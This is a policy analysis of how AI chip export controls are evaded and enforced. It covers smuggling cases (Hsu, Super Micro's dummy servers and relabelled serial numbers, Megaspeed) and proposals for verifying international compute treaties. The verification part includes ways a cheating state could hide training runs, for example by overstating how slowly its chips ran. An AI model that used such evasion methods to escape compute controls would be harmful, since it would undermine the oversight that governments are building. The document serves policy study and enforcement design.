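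Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If only 2 million chips a year went abroad in eight-chip servers, a dozen officers would each have about 21,000 new servers to track. Most servers go to a few well-known companies, so the officers don't need to see every one, but they need good leads on those that go to other buyers.

### How many chips get through?

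Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, because investigators learn only about the smugglers they catch. The CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of smuggled orders and offers of chips for sale in China. The median would be enough for four reference runs at once, but 10,000 chips would be too few for one.

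Known cases give only a minimum estimate of the scale of chip smuggling. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a government statement quoted in *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* (Hindustan Times).

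In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and argued that systems weighing nearly two tonnes would be hard to smuggle. His argument holds for Nvidia's largest racks, but a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg and fits in an ordinary crate.

A guilty plea later that year contradicted him. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company near Houston, admitted smuggling H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports the local US attorney's claim that this was the first conviction for AI chip diversion, three years after the controls began. Hsu bought or tried to buy about $160 million worth of chips. About $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade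 AI chips*, and agents stopped most of the rest.

Basic KYC checks might have stopped Hsu much earlier. His company had done no business for ten years, used a vacant office suite and had hardly any assets, yet it received more than $50 million from sources tied to China. A supplier that visited the office or asked where the money came from would have had good reason to refuse the order.

Smuggling 140,000 Nvidia chips into China would be a considerable gain for Chinese developers. Huawei shipped just over 300,000 accelerators there in the first half of 2025, and most were weaker than Nvidia's. Nvidia could still argue correctly that 140,000 chips would be small compared with its total sales, but what else Chinese buyers can get matters more.

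### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they hid the real buyers in China by sending the servers through a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in court papers, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them on.

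It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. If each chip accounts for $40,000 to $60,000 of a server's price, that is roughly 42,000 to 62,000 chips, more than the reference run needs. The department does not give a total for servers that reached China, but alleges that at least $510 million of them did in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Huang made his claim about diversion around the end of that period.

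Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and Alibaba as one of several final customers, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing when the article appeared. Alibaba denied any involvement, and Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

The earliest known warning came from Super Micro's sales figures. Company-1, the front company, spent nearly $100 million in the quarter ending June 2024, and the rapid growth led Super Micro's compliance staff to pause shipments and do an audit that October. They paused shipments again in April 2025, but soon lifted the hold. *Inside Job* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Company-1 accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned over the two years.

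Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

The AI Diffusion Rule also gave the group a deadline, because it would have required licences for shipments to Southeast Asia from mid-May 2025. Liaw allegedly urged a Company-1 executive in January to speed up orders before then. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reports that about a fifth of the shipments by value went out in the final weeks.

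In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors visited Company-1's warehouses. The defendants had allegedly filled the buildings with thousands of dummy servers, which looked right but didn't work. Several days later BIS asked Super Micro to stop all shipments to Company-1. Before BIS's own inspection in December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial numbers so they could move them onto the dummies.

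Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by then. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. Taiwan has opened its own case and in August indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, over forged export documents (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

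Super Micro's compliance staff asked where the servers would go, but people inside both companies allegedly forged the answers, so more know-your-customer (KYC) questions probably wouldn't have helped. An independent investigator might have done better by calling the landlords named in the leases.

The inspections could have worked if the inspectors had switched on a random sample of servers, since the dummies couldn't run. Timing tests would have been even harder to cheat. If every chip had to respond to one within, say, 60 days of delivery, thousands would have been overdue before the biggest shipments left in spring 2025.

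### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a much less certain case. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that the company began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. It spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips within roughly a year. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites a higher figure from Bloomberg of at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, which would make Megaspeed Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

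The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. That September, American officials visited a Malaysian data centre used by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. Some of the chips were still in their boxes, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The officials suspected that someone planned to send the chips on to China, but they had no proof.

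In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS inspected Megaspeed in Singapore the same month. Yet when the New York Times published its investigation that October, Nvidia's spokesperson said Nvidia had found no Chinese shareholders in Megaspeed and no evidence of smuggling. Nvidia may have stopped sales purely as a precaution, but its statement gave little idea of how seriously it took the case.

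BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after news outlets had reported an affair between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect the executive of spying for China, but Beijing denies the claim. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025 and the government had held off listing DeepSeek.

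BIS needs only reasonable grounds for concern to list a company, not a criminal conviction. It may have delayed acting on Megaspeed for investigative reasons, but MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of ignoring repeated warnings. Officials had known about Megaspeed for two years, so it is hard to believe that evidence alone decided the matter.

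The government has still not shown that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* reports that the company rejects the allegations. Megaspeed may instead have rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, which the law then largely allowed.

Timing tests could have settled the question of the boxed chips by showing whether they later came online in Malaysia, though the tests couldn't have shown who was using them. The 2024 inspection left officials suspicious but without an answer. They would have learned more from a second visit a few months later with a list of serial numbers.

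Know-your-customer (KYC) checks on remote customers would have been more useful for finding out who used the chips, but the data centre wasn't in a position to make them. According to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*, Speedmatrix was a tenant that brought its own servers. In this arrangement, called colocation, the data centre supplies space and power and may never learn who uses the computing. Speedmatrix would have had to check its own customers and report them honestly.

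### Sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries

The third case may not have involved deception. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This left it unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could now buy chips without a licence, despite the 2023 control on chips for companies headquartered in China.

The doubt lasted a year. In late May 2026 an unsigned paper dated 29 May circulated in Washington, claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On Sunday 31 May, BIS published guidance that the licence requirement did apply to subsidiaries abroad. It described the guidance as a clarification of the 2023 rules, and later described its new reading on remote use in much the same way.

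A Reuters report in Khaleej Times quotes one industry source's estimate that exporters had sent hundreds of thousands of chips this way. If that one person's rough estimate is right, more chips may have left through a gap in the law than smugglers moved in a typical year. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because BIS's letter already barred it from such sales. It is unclear what companies without such a letter did, including other chip designers and perhaps some of the server makers that buy Nvidia's chips.

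None of the three kinds of check would have exposed the gap by itself. A timing test or an inspector would have found the chips in Malaysia, where the seller had said they were. KYC would have identified the Chinese parent company, but a seller who believed the sale was legal had no reason to refuse or report it. A register of exported chips that recorded each buyer's ultimate parent would have helped far more, because BIS could have seen the sales growing and asked why.

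The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, or bar suppliers from servicing them. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, also warned that it left a second gap, because chip factories such as TSMC no longer had to make extra checks that a customer wasn't a front for a Chinese company. BIS revised the requirements for chip factories in its November rule on remote access.

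### Help from Malaysia, Singapore and China

After a chip leaves the United States, BIS depends on other governments' officials. Malaysia is the most important of these governments, with 117 approved data-centre projects, at least 55 of them already operating. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export or tranship advanced AI chips of American origin. But on 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

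Malaysia plans to collect the information itself under a new law. Data centres would have to disclose how many controlled chips they import, how much electricity they use, where they are and who operates them. They would not have to report chips outside the US controls. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027, so American officials can't rely on it yet.

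The electricity figures would be only a rough check on the number of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, an H200 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and neither necessarily draws its full rating. Chips using 7 megawatts could be 10,000 H200s or 7,000 B200s, before counting cooling and other equipment. The figures could still expose a warehouse of dummy servers, which would use almost no power. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for all the power they reserve, used or not, which would make it more expensive to rent a data centre as a cover for smuggling.

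Investigations are harder. On 12 November Johari said he could see no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Less than two weeks later he said agencies were looking into the company. He also said he had seen no documents proving that data-centre tenants re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

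Singapore has been quicker to prosecute, but for breaches of its own laws. After an anonymous tip, police raided 22 places in February 2025 and charged three men with fraud. Prosecutors allege that the men lied to suppliers about who would receive servers, an offence with a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister said the country had "no visibility beyond our borders", according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

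"We do not enforce America's export controls," Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore is instead negotiating a way to share information so that the United States can enforce them itself.

American officials haven't always shared what they know either. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 but learned of the American investigation only when BIS arrived for its inspection in June, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Singapore's government also says the FBI and the Justice Department gave it little information about Super Micro, despite repeated requests since September 2025. Super Micro disputes the related complaint that the company gave only limited cooperation,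 according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* If the two countries had compared files in early 2025, each might have supplied some of the information the other lacked.

The United States can also pressure reluctant governments. In its November rule, it threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). This might persuade Malaysia to pass its bill faster, but Malaysian customs officers would still lack the list of buyers, which only the sellers have.

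A lawful sale of an H200 to China needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments, because Beijing must approve the import. Eastland reports that Nvidia recently said it had stopped selling its licensed H200s. Beijing can therefore limit lawful purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers, but it has little reason to help the United States find smuggled chips.

### Paying people to come forward

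Much of what governments have learned about leaks came from people rather than technology, including the anonymous tip in Singapore and the unsigned paper in Washington. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give informants whose original information led to a fine 10% to 30% of the amount collected. BIS would have to protect informants from retaliation and provide a secure way to report violations. If it found a report credible, it would have to open an investigation within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days.

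The House still has to pass the bill by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

An informant could receive between $102 million and $306 million if BIS fined a solvent company twice the value of $510 million in illegal shipments and collected all of it. That might well tempt an employee who had watched colleagues label dummy servers to report them. But the informant would get nothing if BIS couldn't collect the fine, and a shell company like Hsu's has almost no assets to pay one. The incentive is therefore strongest for employees of large manufacturers and cloud companies. The bill would fund the scheme from fines and appropriate no new money, so BIS might have to meet the 60-day deadline with its existing staff.

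Two other bills, due to join the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, would tighten the controls themselves. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict allied countries' sales of chipmaking tools to China.

### Do the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence that chip controls hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. The smuggling cases also suggest that domestic chips were too weak or too scarce, since buyers would otherwise have had little reason to pay for brokers, forged leases and thousands of fake servers.

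Huang thinks American companies need to be able to compete in China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The argument is that the controls give Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win, and that their money and experience help it build better chips. Beijing's import approvals make it hard to tell how much of Huawei's growth is due to the controls.

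A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has less computing power immediately, while a domestic replacement takes years to design and manufacture. The Match Act is meant to lengthen that delay, but it would also make allies share the cost. The Dutch company ASML, for example, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Weak enforcement may combine the disadvantages of both approaches, because Chinese developers still get some of the chips while the threat of losing them gives Chinese companies a good reason to invest in alternatives. Stronger enforcement would reduce the supply of smuggled chips but increase the incentive to invest. For the next few years, the lost supply probably matters more than the added incentive, since Huawei's output is still so small compared with Nvidia's. That could change if Chinese factories overcome their shortage of high-bandwidth memory, because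 developers there would then have much less need for the chips that BIS is trying to track.

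## Could an international body enforce them?

Neither BIS nor Chinese officials can inspect data centres in the other's country without permission. If the US and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want somebody to check that the other was complying. No international body does this today, but researchers have worked out in some detail how one might.

### What the body would do

Suppose a group of states agreed to require permission for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Each state would first declare the type, serial number and location of each of its AI chips. The international body would enter the chips in a register and update it as companies made, sold, moved or scrapped them.

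Inspectors would visit the declared data centres and compare the chips there with the register. They would also have to verify what the chips were computing, since they couldn't learn that by counting them. Meanwhile, they would look for undeclared data centres using sales records, electricity data, satellite images and tips from employees. Ansari adds infrared images, which can reveal the heat from a hidden site.

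If the inspectors found a breach, they would report it to the member states. The body would have no police or army, so any punishment would depend on what those states were willing to do.

Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Belfield for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield also proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. He would add national rules based on training compute and an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI.

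### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The most detailed design comes from MIRI, the institute that favours a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with a commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the reference run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

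The ban on training models above 10²⁴ FLOP would set AI development back, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 such models by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold partly because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute. They would also restrict research.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would set policy, and a technical body would do the daily work. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve any run in the monitored range in writing before it began. The developer would have to show them its training code and data, but they couldn't take copies. A university in Brazil would need permission from both the United States and China for a 90-day run on 33 H100s. I doubt many governments would accept that without a seat on the council, which the draft allows the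 founders to offer.

The rules on chips would apply to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, put them in declared facilities and send the technical body a register. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't report a chip as scrapped and secretly keep it.

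Some mix of resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and functions built into the chips would monitor declared sites continuously. If the technical body couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Normally, only members could buy chips, which would give states a reason to join.

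Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Their combined TPP is about 253,000, or about 2% of the limit in the November 2026 rule. Under the reference run's assumptions, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit training and estimate about a week and two years, respectively.

The limit is more restrictive for owners of gaming cards. Forty-eight RTX 4090s in one room would exceed it, so a large internet café with these cards might have to declare itself to an international inspectorate.

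Twenty-one secret sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days if they lost no time to slow links. The draft would count them as one cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would have to find them first. This is a realistic worry, because scattered participants trained Covenant-72B with about half of 10²⁴ FLOP. The organisers expected each participant to have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

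A treaty with a higher compute limit would be much easier to enforce. A secret training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 325 H100s for 90 days, or one in every 53,000 of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time needs one in every 530. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the enforcing body could miss a hundred times as many chips before the treaty failed, but the treaty would allow training that MIRI considers too dangerous.

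### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have managed

The IAEA has cameras, seals and inspectors at hundreds of nuclear sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The table compares both bodies with the draft AI treaty.

| | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Weapons, factories and tonnes of listed chemicals | Chips and FLOP |
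| Who grants access | Each state, through its own agreement with the IAEA | Members accept routine visits, and any member can demand a "challenge" inspection of another | States accept constant monitoring of declared sites, and the Executive Council approves challenge inspections |
| How cheating came to light | Laboratory samples in North Korea, a lost war in Iraq | Investigations of attacks in Syria | No record yet |
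| Time to build | Proposed in 1953, working from 1957, much stronger powers from 1997 | More than ten years of talks, then four more before the treaty took effect in 1997 | 120 days for the register, after however long the negotiations take |
| Who punishes | The UN Security Council, if it agrees | Members can suspend a state's rights or refer it to the UN | Member states, starting with sanctions |

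Iraq's case is the most worrying for AI. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme in undeclared facilities, including buildings at a site the inspectors visited. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to sign it.

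North Korea is a more encouraging example of detection. In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council. But detection did not stop the government from later leaving the NPT and testing a bomb.

The OPCW's inspectors have overseen the destruction of every chemical stockpile that a member has declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, used sarin again in 2017, according to OPCW investigators. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had repeatedly used its Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government.

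Inspections may be easier to block under the draft AI treaty than under the chemical weapons treaty. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes to stop it, although no member appears ever to have asked for one. Under the draft AI treaty, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. This seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of itself, unless the detailed inspection rules override the consensus requirement. Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, which the draft relies on heavily.

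The 120-day deadline looks very optimistic compared with these histories, since the nuclear arms treaty START took nine years to negotiate. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet and propose building up to the treaty in stages.

### Are chips like plutonium?

Like nuclear material, advanced AI chips come from few factories, are hard to hide in bulk and do little harm in small amounts. Chips are in some ways easier to track. Inspectors can count them exactly and check their serial numbers, whereas a factory that separates plutonium handles it as a liquid in tanks and pipes and can measure it only approximately. Most AI chips are also obsolete within several years, while plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years.

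Cheating would mostly be easier with chips than with nuclear material. Plutonium is radioactive and leaves traces that inspectors can find in dust, but a chip leaves no trace when somebody moves it. Most uranium in civilian reactors would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, whereas a chip that runs a chatbot can train a banned model without being altered. The person using the chip may also be in another country.

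The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and has used that figure for decades. The equivalent amount of computing power for AI would shrink every year as algorithms improved.

A breach would also be harder to contain. A country that secretly trains one dangerous model can easily copy it, whereas each additional nuclear bomb requires more material. Four states acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT or after leaving it, and many people still consider the treaty a success. Scher and colleagues argue that even one such failure would be unacceptable under a treaty on superintelligence. If they are right about the danger, this is a good argument for strict inspection, but it also means the inspectors would have to outperform the IAEA at a harder task.

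### How could each side trust the evidence?

China has little reason to believe a report signed by an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip. A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem, but the data centre's owner may suspect it is a spying device, and the inspectors may suspect the owner has tampered with it. Neither side will want to show the other its models, data or code.

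In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose checking compliance with six kinds of evidence, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Their checks would cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, not smaller clusters. They set no FLOP limit because the same checks could support many rules, such as a duty to test whether a model helps people make weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely.

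| Evidence | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A protected log of the chip's work | The other side may have built in a flaw |
| Devices that tap the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs hardware that both sides have checked |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs a separate set of trusted computers for the analysis |
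| Whistleblowers | False declarations and hidden sites | Staff may be loyal to the project |
| Interviews with staff | The same | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | The same | Other states can't easily confirm it |

Suppose the owner of 32,500 H100s declares that the chips only ran chatbots for 90 days. The owner keeps a log of the work and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the entry contains, but it would expose any later change. The inspectors choose entries at random. A small group of computers, guarded by both sides, then reruns that work with the owner's model and reports to the inspectors only whether the results match the log.

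Inspectors would need 44 random checks to have a 99% chance of catching at least one false entry if 10% of the entries were false, and 459 checks if only 1% were. That is a manageable number, but the checks work only if the owner can't make a false entry pass the test.

However, an owner could log only genuine work and exaggerate how long it took. If the chips really ran at 50% of their peak speed and the owner claimed 40%, they could finish the declared work in 80% of the time. The remaining 20% would be enough for a secret run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft. Inspectors would therefore need to know how fast the work could have run, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

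Military data centres are harder still. Scher and colleagues propose giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relying more on automatic monitoring. Most governments would insist on something like this, but a military site is an obvious place to hide a banned project, and automatic monitoring methods are the least ready for use.

Whistleblower schemes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, and the IAEA already uses cameras and seals on a large scale. AI chips with some of the necessary security features are common. Location tests and workload classifiers have worked in small trials, but no government appears to have tested a complete system on another government's data centre.

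Baker and colleagues, whose working paper draws on 18 expert interviews, found a plausible way to overcome every obstacle they identified. But they expect that states could defeat the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done.

### What governments did in 2026

The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but nothing they have announced so far appears to involve counting chips or inspecting data centres. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. According to China's account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, they agreed at their Washington summit in September to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and planned the next talks for November.

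Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even this modest channel would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, the former official who had warned about gaps in the export rules, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

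In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American remote-access rule took effect. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, and that week China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

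A Chinese scholar quoted by TAG24 suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Separate meetings may help the warning channel, but two governments would have to discuss chips to design a chip register.

Smaller countries and people in the industry pushed for something stronger. In July more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging Washington to regulate AI and slow its advance. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* reports that 20 countries and the European Union endorsed a joint statement on 21 September. The United States, China and India did not sign it.

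The leaders of Finland and Norway launched that statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, but it commits nobody to anything, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea over its UN connection.

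Two days later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged countries at the UN Security Council to cooperate on safety standards (Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026)). A former OECD official argues in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* that the Council should have considered the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, and complains that many of its members worried about intruding on other UN agencies.

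China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, also disagree about the UN. China wants it to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A direct agreement between the two therefore looks more likely than a UN agency. The two governments were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

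### A treaty for everyone or a club of chip producers?

The best argument for a treaty body is that neither the United States nor China will hold back for long unless it can see that the other is doing the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Export controls can't show China that American developers are holding back. Inspectors could work in both countries only under an arrangement that both accept.

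Today's lack of political will may not last. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis pushed hostile governments to cooperate fairly quickly. An AI disaster might do the same, and governments would then need methods that already worked. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), by Robinson and Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW for eight years, also argues that states have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

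The alternative is a club of the countries that control the supply of advanced chips, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. They could agree to sell only to data centres that joined a common register and admitted inspectors. A country that refused would lose access to most of the world's new AI chips. The club would not need China's consent, so it could start much sooner.

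IPS Journal gives two examples of how quickly smaller groups can act. Governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the 1973 oil shock, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force now publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are more cautious with those countries. CoCom is a closer precedent. Western countries used it to coordinate their export controls against the Communist bloc, including controls on semiconductors.

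Another argument for the club is that Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, is not a UN member. A treaty could still cover Taiwan, however. The IAEA already inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States.

The club's main weakness is that it couldn't see what China did with Huawei's chips, or with the Nvidia chips China already has. It would also depend heavily on the US government. The same article describes how the agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax fell apart after Trump withdrew the United States from it. And if American companies were exempt from inspection, other countries would reasonably see the club as a larger version of US export controls.

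The club would be more useful if its members inspected their own data centres first. American and Dutch inspectors could try out registers, sensors and random checks on each other, where a mistake would be embarrassing but wouldn't cause a crisis. China would still have to examine the devices for itself before trusting them, but they would already have been used in real inspections. The risk is that the delay would leave inspectors under a later treaty with many more Chinese-made chips to find.

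## Could startups or chipmakers do the enforcing?

Whether governments act through a treaty or a club, somebody has to build the sensors and run the servers, and private companies could probably start sooner than a new international body. It is less clear how much of the enforcing they could do, because enforcing involves several different jobs.

### Inventing, operating and punishing

Companies can develop and run the timing tests used to check where chips are, but only a government can search a warehouse, impose a fine or prosecute. Suppose a chip in Johor stops responding to its tests. One company may have invented the test and written the software, while another may run the landmark servers, keep the register and ask the owner where the chip has gone. If the owner sold it to a smuggler, a government would have to punish the sale.

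A company can still refuse to do business with the owner. That refusal hurts the owner if the company makes the world's most popular AI chips, but the owner may welcome it from a startup that sells location software.

The Chip Security Act would leave enforcement authority with the Commerce Department. In March 2026, after prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants, the bill's lead sponsors asked the Commerce Secretary to start carrying out some of its provisions before Congress had passed it (*Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2026).

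A geofence disables or restricts a chip outside an approved area, so whoever runs the location test can switch off other people's computers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warns in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the operator might act unilaterally, even on inconsistent data. He considers location verification alone much safer because it adds no way to shut a chip down. A private operator should therefore be limited to reporting what it finds.

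### The companies behind the June 2026 letter

On 18 June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* names GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis among them and notes that they would probably profit from the requirements. The companies argued that verification was technically feasible and would bring American chipmakers faster export approvals and more sales. But the Semiconductor Industry Association predicts that rushed and unproven features would make the world lose trust in American chips. Neither side seems to have published figures.

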